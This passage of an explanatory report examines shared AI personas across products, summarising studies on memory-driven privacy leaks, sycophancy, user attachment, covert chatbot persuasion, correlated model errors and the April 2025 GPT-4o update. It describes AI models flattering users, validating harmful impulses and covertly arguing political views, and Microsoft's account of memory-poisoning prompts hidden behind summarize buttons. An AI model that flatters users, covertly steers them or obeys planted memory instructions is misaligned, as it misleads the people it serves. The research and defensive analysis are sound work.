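Other training can undo such gains. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, trained several models on 3,000 harmless examples of office help. In one version of the examples, the assistant used any information it could reach, and in the other it asked before using information from elsewhere. Training on the first version reduced accuracy on a test of privacy judgments by an average of 70% relative to the original models, and on CIMemories by 15%. Training on the second had almost no effect.

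Training on emotionally supportive conversations also weakened privacy, by 20% to 24% on the first of those tests, so a persona's character can directly affect how it handles memory. A company that trains its assistant to be warmer so that people like Ana feel understood might also make it more likely to repeat what they say. The company might not notice, because the models' results on an ordinary safety test changed by no more than 2%. These results come from older models, including GPT-4o mini, and newer ones may be less affected.

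### Access rules

Filters and training both depend on a model's judgment. An access rule works more like the permissions on a shared folder, where software decides what the model may read before it sees anything. Liu proposes recording who was present when the assistant learned each fact. The assistant can use the fact later only if everyone in the current conversation was in that original group:

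V(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*F*)

V(*C*) is the set of people who can see conversation *C*, Aud(*F*) is the set of people who were present when fact *F* was disclosed, and ⊆ means every member of the first set is also in the second. If the software can't tell who is present, it allows only public facts.

Suppose Ana tells the assistant about her panic attacks when no one else is present, and the assistant later joins a group chat with her and her manager. Her manager was not there when she described the attacks, so the software leaves them out of the prompt, and the model cannot reveal or hint at something it has not read. In 79 simulated scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the prompt. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from the design of the rule, so the test mainly checks that the software works as intended.

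The rule can also block harmless facts. If Ana tells her manager and a colleague separately that she will be away in June, the assistant can't use this in a chat with both of them, even though both already know. Liu accepts this limitation because guessing what people know would bring back the risk of leaks.

The rule has a more serious gap when Ana is alone with the assistant. She was the only person present when she described her panic attacks, and she is the only person present when she asks for a draft email to her manager. The rule therefore allows the model to access the memory, and the model can mention the panic attacks in the email. To prevent this, the software would have to count the manager as part of the audience as soon as Ana named the recipient.

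The rule also doesn't separate Ana's health from her shopping, since she is alone in both apps. To keep them apart, a company has to divide the memory by setting as well as by audience. Microsoft does this for Copilot's work and personal accounts, and ChatGPT's project-only memory lets users do it themselves. A complete division also blocks information Ana might want to carry over, such as her preference for short replies. A company could share such preferences across its products and keep health information in the app where she mentioned it unless she chose otherwise, but its software would still have to recognize which remarks were about her health.

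## Does an assistant's influence grow as it remembers and accompanies a person?

An assistant could gain influence over Ana if it agrees with her more often, if she becomes attached to it, or if it gradually changes her opinions. Memory makes many models more agreeable, and some much more so. Attachment can grow over weeks of use, but it seems to depend more on the assistant's character and on regular contact than on memory. In an eight-week experiment, a chatbot that quietly argued against people's political views hardly changed those views.

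### Agreement with and without a memory profile

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested sycophancy with real people's conversations. They asked 38 US college students to replace their usual chatbot for two weeks with one that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, on about ten different days. A model then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

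The researchers next asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers judge whether they were at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in all ten cases. GPT-4o judged the models' replies, counting one as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. Its judgments matched the majority view of three human checkers on 81.5% of a sample.

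The table shows how often each model was sycophantic with no background text, and how many percentage points that rate changed when the model read background text first. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The "unrelated text" was machine-written conversations that contained nothing about the student.

| Model | No background | Unrelated text | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
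|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9* | +12* | +45* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 | +2 | +33* |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5* | +4* | +16* |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9* | +5 | +3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15* | +25* | −6 |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in roughly 75% of replies, up from 30% without one. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so a profile doesn't make every model more agreeable.

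For Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarized. Jain and colleagues suggest that this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may matter more than the information about the user. Two other results suggest that knowing the user was not the main cause. Three models became more agreeable after reading the unrelated text, and the two models that the researchers asked to describe each student's personality were not reliably more agreeable when the description was accurate.

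Knowledge of the user mattered more in a second test, on politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Access to a student's conversations made no reliable difference overall. But explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views when the model had inferred those views very accurately than when it could not infer them. A model may need to know more about a user to slant an explanation toward their politics than to take their side in a quarrel, which may require very little knowledge of them.

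The sample was small and consisted entirely of students, and the researchers built the profiles with a simple method that may differ from what companies use. They also chose conflicts in which the user was at fault, so the rates don't describe ordinary advice. Still, Pulipaka and colleagues arrived at a median sycophancy rate of 97.8% by selecting cases for their ability to make models fail, whereas this study did not choose its conflicts that way.

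### Whose profile it is

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated the effect of a user's own profile on a model's agreeableness from the effect of other text. If any personal-sounding text made a model more agreeable, the content of Ana's memories would hardly matter. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages for invented users with detailed histories. Each message contained a claim, and the researchers recorded beforehand how well founded it was. They counted a reply as inappropriate agreement only if it failed to challenge a claim that called for a challenge, so agreeing with a true claim did not count against a model.

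They then placed different texts before the message and compared the replies of 14 models with their replies to the message alone.

| Text placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +7.0 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 |
| The user's profile, then long technical text | +2.4 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
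| Another user's profile | Little change |
| Long technical text, no profile | −1.5 |

The profile raised agreement only when it belonged to the right person. Personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different invented user, while technical text slightly lowered it. An assistant that has just read Ana's chats about her panic attacks might therefore be gentler about a weak argument in her presentation, even though the chats are unrelated to the presentation.

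The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its increase here was at most 21.4 points, less than half the 45 that Jain and colleagues found. The studies differed in their questions and their definitions of sycophancy, so the 45-point figure is a poor guide to memory's effect in general.

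The profile raised inappropriate agreement by almost the same amount for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94). Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately, on average, with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this part of their work a stress test because the profiles are explicit and the users are invented. A real memory store is messier and may contain nothing relevant to the question.

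### How a memory can keep a mistake and lose the correction

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, trace some of this agreement to how software writes memories. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception and an assistant responded. A model later had to answer a question on the same subject, with access either to the whole conversation or to short notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it.

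Their measure counts only questions that the model could answer correctly without any history:

Sycophancy = answers that changed to the user's mistaken one ÷ answers that were correct without any history

On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 scored 5.7% when it could read the whole conversation. With notes from a memory system, it scored 18.1% using Zep, 34.3% using MemOS and 41.2% using Mem0. The increase was far smaller on questions about science and medicine, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

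The notes tend to record what the user said and leave out the assistant's reply. Suppose Ana says that coffee can't be causing her panic attacks, and the assistant explains that caffeine can trigger them. The software might save only "User believes coffee does not affect her panic attacks". The next time she asks about triggers, the model reads her opinion without the assistant's explanation.

Mem0's rate on the moral dilemmas was similar whether the assistant had been supportive (43.7%) or critical (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% if the user then admitted the mistake, so a correction was much more likely to last if the user explicitly accepted it. Zep's rate did fall when the assistant objected, from 24.8% to 15.7%, so a memory system can preserve some of the assistant's side of the conversation. Bensal and colleagues also reduced sycophancy substantially by including the assistant's replies in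 the extraction, or by storing a summary of the conversation instead of separate notes.

The same mechanism can also improve an answer. In moral dilemmas where the user had been right and the model would have been wrong, the stored notes led the model to the correct answer 72% to 87% of the time. This kind of memory gives Ana more influence over the assistant, which then presents her own beliefs to her as advice.

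### Four weeks with warmer and colder chatbots

A character can also affect people through the attachment they form to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials of British adults, run at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the shorter one, 1,506 people had one session and answered another survey about a month later.

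The researchers adjusted the chatbot's warmth with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations. If *h* is the model's internal state at one layer and *v* is the vector, the adjusted state is:

*h* + λ*v*

The researchers used five values of λ, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (humorous, emotional and claiming to have experiences of its own). This method made the character more stable than a written instruction would have, because participants could not easily persuade the model to drop it. They also randomly chose whether each person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot had memory.

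In the first session, people rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people had slowly come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so.

Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call *separation distress*. It rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session trial, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

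Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. The pattern comes from participants' ratings and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

The month of conversations brought little lasting benefit. Warm versions improved people's mood just after a conversation, but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health by the end. People who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores vary.)

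Attachment peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and was lower at the warmest setting, which some people may have found excessive. Among 100 existing models scored on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. Commercial assistants may therefore already be fairly close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

### What memory added

Half the people in the longer trial had a chatbot with memory. After each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a summary, and the software added it to the system prompt for later sessions. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember previous conversations, people whose chatbot had memory answered 83.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.0 for the others.

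Even so, memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that memory improved some measures of the relationship and did not affect most. Memory did shift people's view of the chatbot 3 points from "tool" toward "friend", and it made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious. The warm character had larger effects on these two measures, 14.5 and 11 points respectively.

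The character could also make people feel remembered. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them. Ana could feel that the office assistant knows her even though it has no record of her.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a shorter trial from Google DeepMind, reached similar conclusions. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third's had neither. As the days went by, people in all three groups found the chatbot more competent and useful. They also felt closer to it, at about the same rate in each group, so regular contact was enough to increase closeness without memory or a profile.

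Akbulut and colleagues also found two smaller differences that deserve a follow-up, though they treat both as exploratory. In a task after the last session, people who had used the chatbot with memory accepted about half a plausible suggestion more than the group with neither, but they were no more likely to accept impossible ones. They also seemed to disclose slightly more, averaging 3.34 personal details per session compared with 3.04, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, memory would encourage people to share more information for the chatbot to remember.

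The instruction to personalize may have had its own effect here too. On the first day, when the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, people assigned to it were less inclined to follow its advice than people in the group with neither. The researchers think the different wording of the system prompts may explain this.

Neither trial shows what happens after years of use. In both, the chatbot had only short summaries of at most a few weeks of conversation, without the mail, photos and calendars that commercial assistants can search.

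### When agreement leads to attachment

Agreement and attachment are connected. When Kirk and colleagues made their model warmer, its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%, though the tests covered a somewhat wider range of settings than the study used with participants. A company that makes its persona warmer may also make it more agreeable.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, directly varied how much a chatbot agreed with its users. For three weeks, US adults discussed personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The study's 1,364 participants also included a group with no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where encouragement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot kept no memory between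 conversations.

People who used the agreeable version became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They felt more understood than people who used the neutral version, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with other people.

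The feeling of being understood grew in this trial, but in the trial by Kirk and colleagues it fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. The trials used different models and conversations, so it is unclear which result would apply to a commercial assistant. In both, people could become attached to a chatbot that remembered nothing.

Users may also prefer the version that affects them most. In a separate study of 500 people who briefly tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

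Trials that randomly gave some people an assistant with memory found little sign that memory made people more attached. These trials are the most direct test of memory's overall effect. The experiments do support parts of the process one might expect, in which memory makes an assistant more agreeable, the agreement makes Ana feel understood, and that feeling attaches her to the persona.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

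The largest of these experiments on a single group of users tested persuasion. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search and voice and recruited registered voters from three US states. They asked people who already used an assistant to bring a summary from it, much as users do with the import tools from Anthropic and Google. Participants used the new chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

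The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

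Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one open conversation. Support for a specific proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month changed by about 1 percentage point after the covert argument, which could easily be chance, and by 21 points after the open conversation.

The covert argument was weak partly because it was rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. That was after the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. They estimated the effect on the people the argument did reach by dividing the overall effect by 0.51, because the hidden instruction had raised the share of people who met the argument by 51 percentage points:

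0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

### Did the influence accumulate?

The weekly surveys found no detectable effect on opinions in the covert group in any week. They also found no clear upward trend, though the effect should have grown if the assistant's influence built up over time. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions didn't change any more. The effect was 0.060 among people who trusted the chatbot before the experiment and 0.021 among those who didn't, but the difference could be due to chance.

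The effect also seems to have faded. It was 0.099 among people who had a conversation with an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 when the researchers extended the window to seven days. They had not planned this comparison, and the people with more recent openings may have differed from the others in other ways.

These results count against the strong claim that a familiar assistant can steadily steer its users without their noticing. The conditions favored the chatbot, which was familiar to its users, often began with notes from their previous assistant, and had eight weeks to argue about a policy on which many Americans have no firm opinion. Even so, people in the covert group were somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

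The experiment is a weaker test of heavy repetition, because "more than twice as many" persuasive conversations meant an average of 1.87 compared with 0.78. It provides little evidence about a person who hears the same argument fifty times.

Velez and colleagues also did not test whether a familiar persona is more persuasive in an open argument than an unfamiliar one making the same case. The chatbot that moved opinions by 0.36 was part of the final survey, not the assistant that participants had used for three months, so strong persuasion evidently didn't require a long acquaintance.

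The familiar chatbot could persuade people when the subject was certain to come up. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it. When instructed to be positive, the chatbot shifted their views by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

### Purchases and personal decisions

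Participants in the covert group rarely talked about anything that led to basic income, but in a shopping app, almost every conversation gives the assistant a chance to influence a purchase. When Ana asks which supplement will help her sleep, she wants a recommendation, so a company that favors one brand doesn't have to work it into a conversation about something else. She may have no opinion about the brands yet. The assistant also only needs to change her beliefs long enough for her to make one purchase.

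Personal decisions also differ from the experiment in how the subject comes up. If Ana asks whether to leave a job that is making her panic attacks worse, she has raised the subject herself and may discuss it for an hour, which is closer to the open conversation than to a passing remark. The greater risk may be that the assistant supports whatever she already leans toward. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the agreeable version reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, though someone who intends to leave a job may never do so.

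Neither of the memory trials followed real purchases or major decisions. The nearest thing to evidence is the finding by Akbulut and colleagues that people accepted a larger number of plausible suggestions from the chatbot with memory, but those suggestions were about alternative uses for a household item.

### From one chatbot to several products

Each participant in these studies used one chatbot in one place, or tried several versions of it side by side. None encountered the same character again in another setting, such as a shop or a car, so any conclusion about persistence across products depends on how each kind of influence works.

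The case is clearest for agreement. If Ana's office software and shopping app both insert her profile into the prompt, both may agree with her more. How much more would depend on the model, any instruction to personalize, and how much text separates the profile from her question, all of which could differ between products.

When products share a memory, a user can also mistake a repeated answer for independent confirmation, a problem that a single chatbot does not have. Ana might ask about coffee in the messaging app and again in the shopping app, and get the same answer because both assistants relied on a note about her own opinion. Giving the shopping assistant a different name would make this worse, because the two answers would seem to come from separate sources.

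Attachment depends more on the character and on contact than on memory, and a persona that appears in several products has more contact with its users. Wiping its memory would probably not prevent attachment, since people became attached to chatbots that had no memory. But the kind of contact also seems to matter. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, by 8.6 points out of 100. An hour of help with a spreadsheet may therefore add very little to the attachment Ana forms by talking to the assistant after a difficult night.

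A persona in several products could also be harder to give up. Someone who deletes a companion app no longer sees the character, but if Ana decided she was relying too much on the assistant in her messaging app, she would still meet it at work and in the car. The studies measured sadness at losing a chatbot, and none tested whether people can cut down on one they keep meeting elsewhere.

A persona present in more products would have more opportunities to persuade, especially in search and shopping, where people ask for information and recommendations. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that extra passing remarks would have little effect, but it is much less reassuring about a persona that selects which products, articles or clinics Ana sees first.

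A direct test would give people two real products and vary the shared character and the shared memory separately, as the MIT researchers did with their robots before the staged job interview. It would need to last for months and record what people bought, whose advice they followed, and how they felt about the assistant.

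## What happens when a shared persona is wrong, tampered with or changed?

Products that share a persona often also share the model and memory behind it, so a fault in any of these can affect all the products at once. With separate systems, faults would more often appear one at a time, and a user who noticed a problem with one assistant could switch to another.

### Second opinions from the same source

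Suppose Ana wants to know whether a herbal sleep remedy is safe with her medication. She asks the assistants in her messaging app, in her shopping app and at work, and all three say yes. Their agreement should reassure her less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

If three advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they are really one adviser in three roles, that chance can be as high as 10%.

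| On a yes-or-no question | Three independent advisers | One adviser in three roles |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 10% |
| At least one wrong | 27.1% | 10% |
| Average number of wrong answers | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 0.14% | 10% |

Sharing a persona doesn't make the average answer worse, and Ana would get at least one wrong answer more often from the independent advisers. But when only some of them are wrong, she can see that they disagree and has a reason to check further, a warning she never gets from a single adviser in three roles.

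Researchers call the broader problem *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan. In 2021, they showed that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off when everyone uses it, because everyone then makes the same errors.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Real assistants fall somewhere between the two columns of the table. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation between models' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions. It averaged 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. If *p* is the error rate and ρ is the correlation, then for two equally accurate advisers:

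P(second is wrong, given that the first is wrong) = *p* + ρ(1 − *p*)

With Ana's 10% error rate, a second opinion from the same model would repeat a mistake about 71% of the time, compared with about 46% for a different model and 10% for an independent adviser.

Begin and colleagues also estimated how many independent forecasters a group of *N* models is worth:

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Ten copies of one model, correlated at 0.70, were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies were hardly better. Giving the copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, raised the figure to about 2. This is the closest test of one model behind several characters, and it suggests that changing the character adds only a little independence. However, the models were small and the questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made their errors more alike.

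*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports higher correlations for rough numerical estimates, about 0.91 within one model and 0.59 between models. In both studies, switching to a different model reduced the shared error but left much of it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

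Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent rankings, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere may have been unsuited to the jobs, in which case the firms were right to reject them.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). This is about two and a half times the rate Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, though 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate. Asking more models therefore protects users less than comparing pairs of them would suggest.

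Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often failed to pick it because the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

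Some of this agreement may arise simply because models fail together on hard questions, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. When they accounted for difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. But they also found that a set of similar models can hide monoculture, because a question that all of them get wrong for the same reason looks like a hard question.

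Ana gets three wrong answers about her medication whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Using more varied models would help less if the questions are simply hard.

### Different names, same source

Ana can't tell from the assistants' names whether their answers are independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. The result doesn't prove that one was built from the other, but a user comparing two products that ran on these models would have gotten almost no second opinion.

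Conversely, two answers from Alexa+ may be more independent than they seem, because it uses many models under one name. But different models can repeat the same mistake if they read the same memory, as in the example of Ana's note about coffee.

People tend to give agreement too much weight. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw the separate outputs behind an AI system's advice. When the outputs agreed, people followed the advice more often and caught fewer of its errors, although the agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. In earlier work cited in the paper, people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation even after researchers had told them not to.

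More advice can still help if the advisers differ. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one or more AI systems, each right 70% of the time. They chose systems that made different mistakes. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. People relied too heavily on a panel that largely agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to follow the others. Ana would probably learn more by asking a pharmacist than by asking the same persona in a third app.

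### Planted memories

Someone outside the company can also cause a shared error by getting a false or biased note into the assistant's memory of a user. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were trying to do this to promote themselves. Over 60 days, its security researchers found more than 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance.

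The prompts were hidden behind buttons that offered to summarize a web page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Every case involved a real business, and ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many succeeded. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported. Microsoft also sells security software, and the post explains how to use it against the problem. The post is good evidence that companies are trying this, but not of how many people have received biased advice as a result.

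The harm depends on where the assistant uses the note. Suppose Ana clicks one of these buttons under an article about anxiety, and her assistant saves the publisher, a supplement company, as a trusted source on sleep. If the note stays in that app, it can bias only the advice she gets there. If other products share the note, her shopping app may put the company's pills at the top of her results, and her office assistant may cite the company's website in a report on staff health.

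She is unlikely to connect any of this with a button she clicked weeks earlier. The recommendations might seem to confirm one another, although they all come from one planted sentence. The shared memory causes the bias, so giving each product a different name and voice would not remove it. No one has tested whether a familiar character makes a planted recommendation more persuasive.

Products that share a memory also give outsiders more ways to plant a note in it. Microsoft warns that instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages can alter an assistant's memory when the assistant processes them. An assistant connected to Ana's mailbox and work files reads much more text written by other people than a simple chat app does, and a note planted through any of that text could reach the other products.

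A planted note can also move to another company's assistant. A pasted list of memories doesn't record where each one came from, so the new assistant could receive the supplement company's claim as one of Ana's own preferences.

Safeguards can limit the damage. Microsoft says it filters known patterns of malicious instructions, separates the user's instructions from outside content, monitors for new attacks, and lets users see and delete saved memories. It advises people to check where a link leads before clicking, and to delete any memory they don't remember creating.

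It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may expose a planted note, but the same model writes the explanation after reading the same memory, so a plausible answer is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

A planted claim is harder to find in a continuously rewritten profile, where it could merge with what the user said. A company could record the source of each memory, ask the user before saving a recommendation that came from outside, and keep such recommendations in the product where they arrived.

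### The over-agreeable update of April 2025

The third kind of failure comes from the company changing the persona. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people and also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

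The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favored agreeable replies. It also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

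OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later described the decision to release as "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company hadn't actively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Users saw the same product name as the week before and had few signs that the advice had changed.

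A persona that stays recognizable while its behavior changes can mislead users, who may keep trusting it as they did before. Suppose Ana has learned that her assistant tells her when an idea is bad. If an update made it more flattering, she might still take its praise of her resignation letter as a considered judgment. If the update covered every product, the office assistant might also approve the letter, which would seem to confirm the first assistant's opinion.

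### The removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested, and within days OpenAI restored it as an option for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) said that some of these customers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

The character could still change unexpectedly after that. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI meant this as a safety measure. For someone like Ana, the assistant's manner could change just as she began to describe a panic attack.

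On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts that had joined a campaign, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in general. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) records similar grief among Japanese users.

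Wu collected 61,846 posts from the same campaign, covering August 2025 to March 2026. People objected to the loss of a companion, but they also questioned whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had handled the decisions reasonably.

### How much distress do such changes cause?

In the broadest study, *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from before and after 19 changes to several AI companions and assistants. They used software to detect signs of distress in the posts and comments and compared the trends with those in unrelated Reddit communities.

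After an average change, the odds that a post contained anxious language rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8%. The odds of suicidal language rose by 11.5%, but the uncertainty range for that figure included the possibility of no change. The stress tended to fade over the following two weeks.

Suicidal language and loneliness increased more when a company removed or severely restricted something that users relied on to maintain the relationship. Do and colleagues put the removal of GPT-4o in this category, but classed the April 2025 update as milder because users could still reach the same model. Loneliness also rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version.

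These are averages across services and don't measure what happened to GPT-4o's users in particular. The researchers mostly selected changes that had already provoked complaints, which probably raises the averages. Public posts can't show whether any individual's mental health worsened, and other events at the time may have affected the results.

People may react less strongly to a change in a general assistant than in a dedicated companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison between ChatGPT's change to GPT-5 and the removal of erotic roleplay from Replika, a companion app. Both changes angered users, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and loss. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to express poor mental health.

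None of these studies followed someone who met the same character in several products. If Ana's assistant changed everywhere, she would meet the new version in her messages, at work and in the car. She couldn't find the old version in any of the company's other products, and a copy rebuilt with another company's model would probably be imperfect. Because attachment can grow with regular contact, people who use the persona in the most places may feel the loss most.

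Changing a shared persona would also disrupt people's work. Lai quotes a user who had relied on GPT-4o as a creative partner and called its sudden removal a blow to their business. Someone who has learned how an assistant expresses doubt, or which instructions it follows well, would have to relearn this in every product at once.

### Repairing every product at once

The main reply to these concerns is that a company can also repair a shared system everywhere at once. By Sunday, 27 April 2025, OpenAI knew that its update had gone wrong. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. If a dozen separately built assistants had developed the same fault, each team would have had to find and fix it.

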